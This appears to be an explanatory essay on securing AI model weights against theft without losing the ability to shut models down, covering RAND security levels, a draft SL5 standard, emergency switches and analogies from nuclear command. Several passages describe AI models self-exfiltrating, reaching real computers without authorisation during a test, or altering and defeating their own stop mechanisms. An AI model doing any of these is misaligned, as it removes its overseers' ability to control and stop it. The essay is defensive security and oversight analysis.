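# Protecting AI model weights from theft while keeping the ability to shut AI systems down

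## Model weights, their theft, and what it means to shut an AI down

A company that develops advanced AI has to protect its systems from theft and be able to turn them off when something goes wrong. The two tasks involve the same buildings, staff and secret keys, so a measure adopted for one can help or obstruct the other.

### What a thief takes

The main target of theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits a very large body of data. When someone asks the model a question, chips turn the question into numbers and combine them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on AI security, described weights as massive matrices (tables of numbers) that companies keep mostly in data centres.

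The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the company stores each one. Anyone can check the size of Kimi K3, because the Chinese company Moonshot has published the model's weights. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual technical word for weights, stored at four bits each. At half a byte per weight, that comes to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the published files at 1.56 terabytes; the difference probably comes from scaling factors and parts of the model that need higher precision. At sixteen bits per weight, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes. Companies that keep their weights secret disclose less, but Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report.

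Anyone with unrestricted access to a file of that size can easily copy it, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second but about half a year at 1 megabit per second, which is why Anthropic and others limit the traffic that can leave sensitive parts of their networks.

A thief who has copied a model's weights needs very little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computing power, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also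 needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. Many employees know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Openly released models show that people can run a model from a copy of its weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes some of the world's most powerful systems as available for anyone to download and run.

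Running a stolen model requires some hardware. If one AI chip holds 200 gigabytes, a 2-terabyte weight file fills ten chips before the model processes any text. A criminal group or a small company could rent the few servers needed to hold those chips.

A company cannot recall a stolen copy of its model because the copy runs without any contact with the company. The copy is identical to the original, which stays in place, and the thief can duplicate it again before anyone notices the theft. Such leaks have already happened. RAND pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, though it treated only one as a clear example of a leading model leaking permanently. Thiergart adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training the company put in before release.

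Weights are still easier to guard than most of an AI company's knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Weights are a discrete file, and a company can gather the copies on a few secured servers. An attacker can also bypass the file, though more slowly, by querying the model many times and training another model to imitate its answers. RAND includes this kind of mimicry in its study.

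### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security personnel and security staff at frontier AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. These include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, tampering with supplies, bugging rooms and, at the extreme, taking over a site by military force. RAND found evidence that most of the vectors have been used, and included a few based on expert judgement. Strong protection against one vector does not make up for weakness against another. For example, an attacker may be able to steal a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights even if the rest of the system is well protected.

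To define how much protection is enough, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and set a security level for each. The resource figures below are for a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same figures.

| Level | What a system at this level should withstand | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
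| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
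| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Thiergart's group has since worked on making it an option for US companies.

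Actual protection has lagged well behind the upper levels. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3. In February 2026 Anthropic described protections against most non-state attackers for its strongest public models. It excluded nation-states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers such insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim fell short of SL3 on this point.

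### Four kinds of shutdown

A shutdown is the deliberate ending of an AI system's operation, but people use the word for at least four acts, which differ in what exactly stops. Peter Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) summarizes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in the summer of 2026, as requiring developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend or shut down" their products.

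*Withdrawing a service* means that the company stops answering outside users. It is the mildest act and the easiest to reverse, since the company only has to reopen access. It can still require several parties to act. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a complete withdrawal would have meant closing four channels. The company's own staff can keep using a withdrawn model, and Anthropic expected a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage by its models to come from internal use.

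*Ending the running copies* also stops internal use. A running copy is the weights loaded into the memory of a group of chips, plus whatever the model is working on. When operators end the processes, the memory clears and unsaved work is lost, but the weight file stays on disk, so the company can start the model again. The difficulty is finding every copy. Anthropic has examined the risk of a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation.

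*Destroying the stored weights* is the only one of the four that is irreversible by design. The company must delete every file and backup or, if it stores the weights only in encrypted form, destroy every copy of the key. After that it would have to train the model again, with all the computing power, data and expertise that takes. If a thief already has a copy, the thief will still have the model after the company has lost it.

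*Powering down a facility* stops everything in the building, including other models and the equipment that records what happened. Files on disk normally survive, so the shutdown can be reversed, but unsaved work is lost and restarting a large site takes time. Cutting only the network connection isolates the copies inside, which can keep running as long as they have power.

All four kinds of shutdown work only on machines that someone can locate and reach. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND whom Hall interviewed, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a worldwide one "almost impossible". Theft limits all four because it puts a copy of the weights on machines that the company doesn't control and may never find.

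### Who may stop a system, and who may attack it

An overseer is a person or body entitled to order or carry out a shutdown. There are five candidates:

- Operators on shift watch the system and can act within minutes, usually on instructions that someone else wrote.
- The company's leadership can order any of the four kinds of shutdown and bears the commercial cost.
- A cloud provider, where the company rents its computing, controls the servers, the network and the power supply.
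- A government can compel the others by law, as the United States tried to do in 2026 with an order against two Anthropic models.
- An outside evaluator, an independent body that tests models, may learn of a danger early but seldom controls any equipment.

There are also five adversaries, and their goals differ. A *thief* wants a copy and may prefer that the original keeps running undisturbed. A *saboteur* wants to damage or halt the system. Thiergart expects rival countries' incentive to sabotage each other to rise steeply once AI does much of AI research, because losing a few weeks could then decide who leads.

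A *corrupt insider* can work for either of them or act alone. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insiders matter especially for shutdown, because the people who can stop a system by definition have privileged access to it.

The AI system itself is also a possible attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment included "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there. The company thought this unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it expected to detect an attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three later incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computers. None of the incidents involved stolen weights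 or resistance to shutdown, but they are reason enough to include models among the attackers to guard against.

The fifth adversary is *an official exceeding their authority*, in government or in the company, who uses genuine credentials improperly. They might halt a rival's system, or block a stop that others are entitled to order. RAND mostly assumes that the adversary is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will have a significantly harder time where a country's intelligence services act against organisations within that country.

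### Telling an order from an attack

Security specialists aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, often called the security triad. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that the system works when authorised people need it. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, and tampering with them breaches integrity. RAND studied only theft, while acknowledging that integrity and availability are also important. Availability does come up at SL5, where security takes priority over it, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

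A shutdown is a deliberate loss of availability. At the servers it can look the same as successful sabotage, because in both cases the processes end and requests go unanswered. The difference is who gave the order and whether they had the right to give it. The equipment therefore has to check that an order is authorized before acting on it, or its designers have to accept that anyone who can reach the equipment can shut the system down.

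The simplest devices make no such check. Vermeer's example of a cutoff is pulling out a cable, which works as well for an intruder as for an operator. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could run only while they receive a regular message from the authorities. An attacker could then halt the chips by blocking the message, just as the authorities could by withholding it. Adding a check reduces this risk, but the equipment will then reject a genuine order if the proof of authority is late, lost or blocked by a broken connection. Someone who can alter the software that performs the check, which is an attack on integrity, can also decide whether the system stops at all.

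### A running example

An invented case with illustrative figures makes designs easier to compare. In this case, a company keeps its most capable model in one isolated facility. The weight file is 2 terabytes, somewhat larger than Kimi K3's. Five parties might have authority to stop the model: the operators on shift, the company's leadership, the cloud provider that owns the servers, a government agency and an outside evaluator. Only the operators are always inside the building. The other four may have to send orders from outside, across the barrier the company built to keep the weights in.

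## Does protecting weights make shutdown harder?

There are two general arguments about whether the barrier around a model's weights will delay a shutdown order from outside. One is that shutdown requires weight security, and the other is that weight security obstructs shutdown. Both seem sound in general terms but weaken once we specify exactly what has to cross the barrier and in which direction.

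### The support argument and the conflict argument

According to the support argument, nobody can shut a model down reliably without first protecting its weights:

1. An overseer can stop only those copies of a model that they can find and reach.
2. Theft creates copies that the overseer cannot find or reach.
3. So an overseer who wants to be able to stop every copy must prevent theft.

The conflict argument concerns the stop path, meaning the chain of people, messages and equipment through which a shutdown order takes effect:

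1. Every stop path is a way in, because it lets someone outside change what the machines inside are doing.
2. Hardening a facility means removing ways in.
3. So hardening a facility removes stop paths.

The first premise of the support argument is close to true by definition, but the second has exceptions. A criminal group that runs a stolen model on rented servers leaves traces with the server company, and a government could order that company to cut the group off. Such an order would not work against a foreign state running the model in its own data centre.

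How much the conclusion matters depends on the kind of danger. If one running copy is misusing its access to the company's systems, the operators can shut that copy down even if a thief has another. If the danger is something the model can do for anyone who runs it, such as helping to design a weapon, it remains after the shutdown if even one copy has been stolen. The argument doesn't apply to a model like Kimi K3, whose maker has already released the weights publicly.

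The support argument also applies when the thief is the model itself. Thiergart argued that companies should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat and contain them strongly enough that a model cannot immediately copy itself out or take over the data centre. She did not expect any containment to hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thought it would give people time to find something better.

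Stealing weights requires a way to get terabytes of data out, while shutting a system down only requires a way to get one command in. The argument that weight security conflicts with shutdown blurs this difference by calling both a "way in". A red button on the machine room wall, for example, can stop the system without carrying data in either direction. The argument's second premise, that protecting weights means closing every way in, is also too strong. A facility that trains and runs models has to admit data, software and staff, so its designers close some ways in and guard the rest.

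A weaker version of the conflict argument still holds despite these objections. Any shutdown mechanism gives somebody power over whether the model runs, and one that uses a network adds software that an attacker may find a flaw in. Thiergart made the general point that more complex systems offer more places to attack, and called for radically simpler ones. A designer who followed that advice would remove remote-management tools early on, but a distant overseer might have been relying on those tools to stop the model.

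### The draft standard for Security Level 5

Whether the weaker version causes trouble in practice depends on which measures a company adopts. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a useful test because it sets out in detail what protection at the top of RAND's scale might require. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it with help from a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June without changing the version number.

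The draft is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It consists of 43 controls, or individual security requirements, most of which adapt entries in a US government catalogue.

Under the draft, a company keeps every machine that can reach protected information inside "Red Zones", which are rooms built to US government standards for handling intelligence material. Everything else is a "Black Zone" and has no network path to that information, even if it is in the same building. The network inside the Red Zones may join several sites through encrypted links but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

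This network contains the weight enclaves, the only places where anyone may use the weights directly, whether to train, run, modify or study a model. Each enclave occupies a single site, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, so a company has to move models between them on encrypted storage devices. The task force calls the enclaves "air-gapped", but it uses the term more loosely than its normal meaning of no network connection at all. New software and requests to the model still cross the boundary through controlled interfaces, and a stop command could cross it too.

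Hardware at an enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

Only software that the company has tested and signed may run inside an enclave, and staff may not write and run code there interactively. The AI chips check the software's digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, before they run anything. The chips must also block the host server from accessing their memory, because encryption cannot cover all of the work. A paper on confidential inference from Anthropic explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs.

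The rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and normally no windows. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out. Racks that hold protected models need a second layer, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason the task force gives is that an advanced model might vary a machine's emissions to communicate. The shielding also blocks incoming signals, so an overseer could not stop the machines by radio.

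One measure in the draft can stop a model without anyone ordering it. AI chips in an enclave must detect tampering, and their response may include erasing the sensitive data they hold. If a chip erased the weights or keys in its memory, the copy running on it would stop. This protects against a thief who opens the hardware, but a saboteur with physical access could also halt the model by disturbing the chips enough to trigger the response.

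### What the outbound cap does and does not slow down

The cap on outbound data deliberately slows communication, but it would not delay a shutdown order, because it applies only to traffic going out. Even at the capped speed, a stop message would take very little time to send, since transfer time is a file's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the 2-terabyte weight file in the example, which contains 16 trillion bits, would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to leave the building. A one-kilobyte stop message contains 8,000 bits and would take 8 milliseconds at the same speed.

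The task force has not set a speed and lists it as an open question. The table shows the consequences of four possible caps. The last column assumes four bytes per token, which is roughly right for uncompressed English text.

| Outbound cap | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Model output the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | about 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | about 310,000 tokens per second |
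| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | about 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | about 31 million tokens per second |

A low cap on outgoing data would constrain a company with millions of customers more than a research team. The task force acknowledges that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. It suggests reducing that output by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing the text a model generates while reasoning. Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep serving models at all at SL5. If they couldn't, there would be no outside service to withdraw, and shutdown would mean stopping the copies in use inside the company.

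The 185-day figure also assumes that the thief wants an exact copy of the file. If the company stores each weight at sixteen bits, a thief with control inside the enclave could first reduce the weights to four bits each, the precision at which Moonshot distributes Kimi K3. This would lower the model's quality somewhat, but it would shrink the file to half a terabyte, which the thief could copy out in about 46 days. A thief who had broken into four enclaves holding the same model could take a quarter of the smaller file from each and finish in about 12 days.

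The delay helps only if someone notices the theft and can stop it. A company that discovers the leak after 30 days and cuts the link has lost about 324 gigabytes, or 16 percent of the file, which is not a working model. If it cannot cut the link, the thief gets the rest. A stop path therefore protects the weights here, a connection missing from both general arguments.

The cap does restrict what outside overseers can learn. A government agency or outside evaluator needs evidence before it orders a shutdown, and that evidence leaves the enclave through the same narrow link. At 1 megabit per second, the link carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for alerts, summaries and selected transcripts but not for the complete internal records of a large training run. Security staff also have reason to distrust large logs, because a thief can hide pieces of the weights in them. An evaluator who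 wants to see everything may have to work inside the Red Zone.

Anthropic already uses a milder form of the method. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a tier of safeguards in the company's safety policy, and announced more than 100 accompanying security controls. They included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of permitted software for staff computers, stricter control of system changes, and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers. The bandwidth limits do not affect a stop command, for the reason just given, but the software list and the change controls could slow down an operator who had to improvise a stop command.

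### An outside order on its way to the machines

Suppose the company in the example has built its facility to the SL5 draft, and at three in the morning the government agency orders all running copies to be shut down. The order would go through roughly these steps.

1. *The agency sends the order.* It cannot send it straight to the machines, because the network inside the Red Zones has no outside connections. It can telephone company staff in a Black Zone, or send a message to the area where the company receives outside data. The order waits until someone answers.

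2. *Someone checks that the order is genuine.* The draft has no procedure for this. If the agency and the company have agreed on codes and contacts in advance, the check may take a minute. If they haven't, the person on duty will probably want to wake a manager and a lawyer.

3. *A message sent as data goes through screening.* All outside data has to enter a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software examines it for malicious content, and a human reviewer has to decide about anything the software flags or fails to process. A stop order is a rare and unusual message, so it could well end up in that queue. Nothing in the draft exempts it.

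4. *A messenger goes through the doors.* The other option is to send a person, who enters through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and proves their identity by more than one method. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may go in unescorted, so an official from the agency would have to wait for an escort. The operators are already inside, but the messenger cannot ring their mobile phones, since the draft bans all wireless devices in Red Zones. A wired line to the control room would save the walk.

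5. *The operators give the command.* If the company has installed a signed stop program in the enclave, this takes seconds. Otherwise the operators can't write a script on the spot, because new code has to go through testing and signing before it may run there. The company may also demand a second person's approval. The draft leaves each company to decide which commands need it, and a stop could be on the list or off it.

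6. *The operators look for whatever is still running.* The draft allows a model to write research programs and run them on confined machines outside the enclave, in the wider protected network. Those programs continue after the model itself has stopped. If the company has enclaves at other sites, each of them needs its own order.

7. *The operators confirm the stop.* A short message goes out, well within the cap.

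Most of the delay in a shutdown comes before anyone touches a computer that holds weights. Isolation, authentication, screening and the rules about people cause this delay, and a company can shorten nearly all of it by preparing. It can sign and install the stop program beforehand, give the control room a wired telephone, agree on codes with outside parties, and exempt the stop command from the rule that some commands need two approvals. None of these steps lets a thief remove 2 terabytes of weights any faster.

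The links between sites are harder to improve. The draft requires two encryption devices in series on each link, made by different suppliers so that one flaw does not defeat both. If either device fails, it blocks all traffic, which protects secrets but also stops a shutdown order from getting through. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and the two fail independently, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one device. The task force says it has not settled on backup arrangements for these devices.

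A company could go further and build a dedicated line that carries only stop orders into the enclave. The receiving equipment would accept a single signed message of fixed length and discard everything else. Hardware can force data to travel in only one direction, so the line could not carry weights out. Attackers might still get malicious code in through a flaw in the receiver, though a device that reads one short message gives them far less to attack than a remote-management system does. If they succeeded, they would still face the outbound cap.

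The more serious risk is that someone steals or misuses the signing key to halt the model. Stop paths into a well-designed enclave therefore threaten the model's availability much more than the secrecy of its weights, and the argument that protecting weights conflicts with shutdown is right about availability. A company afraid of losing a race with a rival state could refuse a stop path for that reason alone.

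The draft also sets no time limit for stopping a model in any of its 43 controls, and adding hardware would not fix this. It does require guards to respond to an intrusion alarm in a Red Zone within five minutes if sensitive material lies in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked away.

### Emergency power switches

Ordinary data centres already have a stop path that bypasses most of the seven steps. The task force took its controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the catalogue's control PE-10, "Emergency Shutoff", an organisation must be able to cut the power to a system or its components in an emergency, put the switches where authorised staff can easily reach them, and protect them from unauthorised use.

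A long-established standard requires that the right people can reach the switch and that other people cannot use it, the two goals that the conflict argument treats as opposed. The usual solution is a covered switch inside a locked room. For cloud services sold to the US government, myctrl.tools' *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* lists the official requirement for labelled, covered switches near more than one exit of the computer area. The cover prevents accidents, but anyone standing next to the switch can lift it, so the locked doors around the room provide the protection against a saboteur.

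A Red Zone would tightly restrict physical access to the switch. Everyone who could reach it would hold the highest clearance or have an escort who did, and at least two cleared people would be present. A company's measures against theft would therefore also protect the switch from strangers, which favors the support argument.

The SL5 draft does not include PE-10, the control on emergency power switches. Its three controls on physical protection cover unescorted access, entrance vestibules and electromagnetic leaks. The draft is openly partial and covers only measures with long lead times, and a company can fit a power switch fairly late, so the omission does not show that the task force has rejected or forgotten emergency switches. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for classified data that includes PE-10, according to myctrl.tools. The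 task force has also deferred measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, where a reader would expect to find rules for shutdown.

Even so, leaving shutdown until later is risky, because the features with long lead times determine which stop paths are possible. A dedicated inbound line has to pass through a shielded wall, and under the draft, every opening in that wall for power, cooling and fire suppression should preserve the barrier. A chip can respond directly to a stop signal only if its designers provided for one before manufacture, and the draft already recommends that companies negotiate security features with chip makers at that stage. A company that considered shutdown only after building its facility might have no cheap option except a power switch inside the building.

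In any case, PE-10 would only partly fill the gap. It suits emergencies in which somebody is in the building and can see the problem. The organisation that owns the system chooses where the switches go, and outside overseers have no role. PE-10 also does not require the switch to work. NIST sets stricter requirements for the valves that shut off water when a pipe leaks, which must be accessible, in working order and known to key personnel. The same three requirements would make sense for a switch that stops an AI system.

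NIST treats destructive stops more strictly. In its guidance on erasing data remotely, it calls for strong authentication so that an unauthorised person cannot wipe the system, and it names destroying the decryption key as one way to erase the data. A company can recover from a power cut but perhaps not from the loss of its stored weights, so it makes sense to protect the power switch with a plastic cover and the erase command with a strong cryptographic check.

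Fires in secure buildings pose a related problem, because outsiders have to get in quickly. NIST advises organisations to identify in advance which emergency responders need clearances to enter restricted areas. A company could do the same for the agency's officials, so that step 4 would not depend on finding an escort at three in the morning.

### Do stop mechanisms attract attackers?

The argument that protecting weights conflicts with shutdown matters in practice mainly if attackers would target stop mechanisms. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has publicly warned that they would, and in 2017 hackers attacked an industrial plant's shutdown system.

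NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* responds to proposals to build a switch into AI chips that can disable them remotely. The company called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argued that a control built permanently into hardware is a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to operate it can use it on every chip that has it, and the chip's owner cannot remove it. NVIDIA's chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so a successful attack could do harm far outside the AI industry.

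Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say all this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the post, by chief security officer David Reber Jr., came after the Chinese regulator summoned the company over suspected security risks in its chips. A company in that position would deny having kill switches whether or not it thought they were sound engineering. The argument could still be correct, but the post does not describe any attack on a kill switch. The Clipper chip was a means of reading messages, so it is a better warning about secret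 access to data than about the power to stop a machine.

Nvidia opposes controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but accepts optional software under the user's control, such as the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone. By that standard, a stop button that an AI company installs in its own facility is acceptable. A switch for the government agency in the example is harder to classify, because the company would know about it but might not be free to refuse it. Nvidia's point about scale still applies, because a switch that works on every chip of one type is a much more attractive target than a switch that works in one building.

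The attack on the industrial plant is better evidence because it actually happened. Many refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of computers that shuts the process down when a reading such as temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. Malware called Triton attacked one such system, Schneider Electric's Triconex, and altered the software in its controllers' memory. In a notice, the FBI described the malware as designed to make physical safety systems stop working or work unsafely. US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack in an indictment unsealed in March 2022.

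The attackers could easily have stopped the plant by issuing a halt command or loading faulty code to make the controller fail, according to TechTarget's report on the findings of the security company FireEye. Instead, they repeatedly tried something more ambitious, and FireEye concluded that their aim went beyond a shutdown. They were tampering with the equipment that would have switched the plant off when it needed to stop, whereas people usually fear that an attacker will use a stop mechanism to switch something off.

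The details also suggest a defence. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, some controllers accepted new code only after someone turned a physical key to the "program" position. On others the key had been left in that position, and the attackers found one of these, connected to equipment for sulphur recovery and burner control. When they installed an early version of Triton, the safety system detected the bad code and shut the refinery down within minutes. The attackers returned several weeks later with password-stealing software.

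The safety system had a sound protection against remote tampering, but staff had left it off. Its second defence, stopping the plant when its own software looked wrong, worked but caused an unplanned shutdown. The plant would have been more dangerous throughout its operation without an emergency shutdown system, so Triton is a good reason to protect the stop mechanism as carefully as the process it controls, rather than to do without one.

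Here the SL5 draft would help shutdown. Its rule that chips run only signed code addresses the weakness that Triton exploited. An attacker could not replace the stop program with a harmless-looking substitute. The rule would have to cover every computer in the stop path, including ordinary servers outside the enclave. Unlike the refinery, an AI company also has to guard against its own model. A model that does much of the company's security work might be able to alter the program meant to stop it, and people who approve thousands of lines of code might not notice. A mechanical switch that no software can reach avoids this problem.

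### Whether anyone can keep a determined state out

According to the argument that protecting weights supports shutdown, control over every copy depends on preventing theft. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether any defence could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

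The people trying hardest to reach SL5 are careful about what they promise. The SL5 Task Force defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation by such a state. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late, though she thought it could still succeed and would at least make attacks much more expensive. She wanted government and industry to work together because companies cannot reach this level alone.

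Most of the obstacles she describes involve people. AI companies employ many foreign engineers whom they cannot replace, US security clearances take too long, and few leading researchers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Dividing information into small compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity more than the companies could bear. The draft standard acknowledges that private background checks are inherently limited against this class of adversary, and that the best available methods for detecting malicious data do not work well enough against sophisticated attackers. It leaves open whether a company that certifies its own buildings provides meaningful assurance.

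In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a concentrated effort to reach that level. The proposal lists attacks the effort would have to cover, including gaining digital access to air-gapped networks, deliberately tampering with the supply of AI software, and exploiting extra copies of sensitive data that have weaker protection. A forgotten backup would help a thief, and it would also prevent a shutdown from destroying all the stored weights.

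On balance, the evidence indicates that a company can make theft slow, expensive and risky for any attacker, but doesn't yet show that it can make theft impossible for the most capable states. The argument that weight security supports shutdown therefore holds in part. Against criminals, most insiders and many state operations, weight security preserves the ability to stop every copy. But if a major power makes the theft a top priority, overseers should plan for the possibility that a shutdown will reach only the copies in the company's own buildings.

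This affects how much delay a company should accept for security. The outbound cap is easy to justify because it doesn't delay a stop order and makes a thief stay in the system for months. Screening and escort rules are harder to justify when they apply to stop orders, because they might add an hour to an urgent shutdown to hinder an attacker who may get in anyway. A short list of pre-arranged exceptions would remove most of that hour.

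## Failing to stop and stopping wrongly

Exempting stop orders from screening would get both genuine and forged orders to the operators sooner. This would make a failure to stop less likely and a false stop more likely. A failure to stop is a justified shutdown that does not happen or comes too late. A false stop is a shutdown that results from error, attack or abuse of authority. Nuclear commanders have struggled with a similar pair of errors for over 70 years, and engineers in the oil and chemical industries have formulas for them.

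### The always/never dilemma

In testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Feaver (2017) called the nuclear version of this problem the "always/never dilemma". A country's weapons must always work when its leaders order their use, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy who thought a first strike could disable them would be tempted to strike early in a crisis. The weapons must also never go off by accident or without authorization, because a single detonation could start an escalating war. An article in War on the Rocks said the weapons should always launch on the order of a legitimate authority and never without a legal order.

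The United States spends heavily to ensure that its nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. Robust communications and constant training support the first goal. For the second, warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon undergoes the spin and altitude changes of an intended flight. Crews also authenticate launch orders, and coded locks called permissive action links make a stolen weapon useless.

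Feaver argues that a measure to prevent one kind of failure can make the other more likely. If leaders let lower commanders fire on their own authority, an enemy cannot paralyse the force by cutting off the leadership, but a confused or disloyal commander might start a war. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate this authority early in a crisis endanger stability. Feaver saw no single best balance and expected governments to keep adjusting it as threats and technology changed.

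For AI, the equivalent demand is that a system always stops when someone entitled to stop it gives the order, and never stops otherwise. Operators can restart a system after most shutdowns, but nobody can undo a nuclear launch. A false stop therefore usually does far less damage than an unauthorised launch, and an AI company can lean towards "always" in a way that a nuclear command cannot. Destroying the stored weights is the exception, and it deserves something closer to nuclear caution. A false stop can still do harm at any hour, because people may rely on an AI system around the clock, whereas warheads sit in storage for decades.

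Unlike a warhead, an AI agent may be able to interfere with the orders sent to it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, points out that a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its stop mechanism operates and act to defeat it. Agents can also stop when they should not. In one case Perez recounts, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner, then instructed the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights, which it did.

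The same trade-off exists in much simpler machines, such as escalators. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because officials feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The local authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

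Trained people hesitate to stop too. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but in a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez, they did so in only about 3 percent of cases. Perez also found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 AI incidents.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

Designers also have to decide what a device does when it breaks or loses power. When the power goes out, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so that people can escape a fire, while a fail-secure one stays locked so that a thief cannot get in by cutting a cable. Builders often need both properties in one door, so they fit a fail-secure lock on the outside and a mechanical handle on the inside.

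A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, is normally safe when stopped, so most designers set up the safety equipment to shut the process down if power or a signal is lost. The main international standard for such equipment even classes a false stop as a "safe failure", as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

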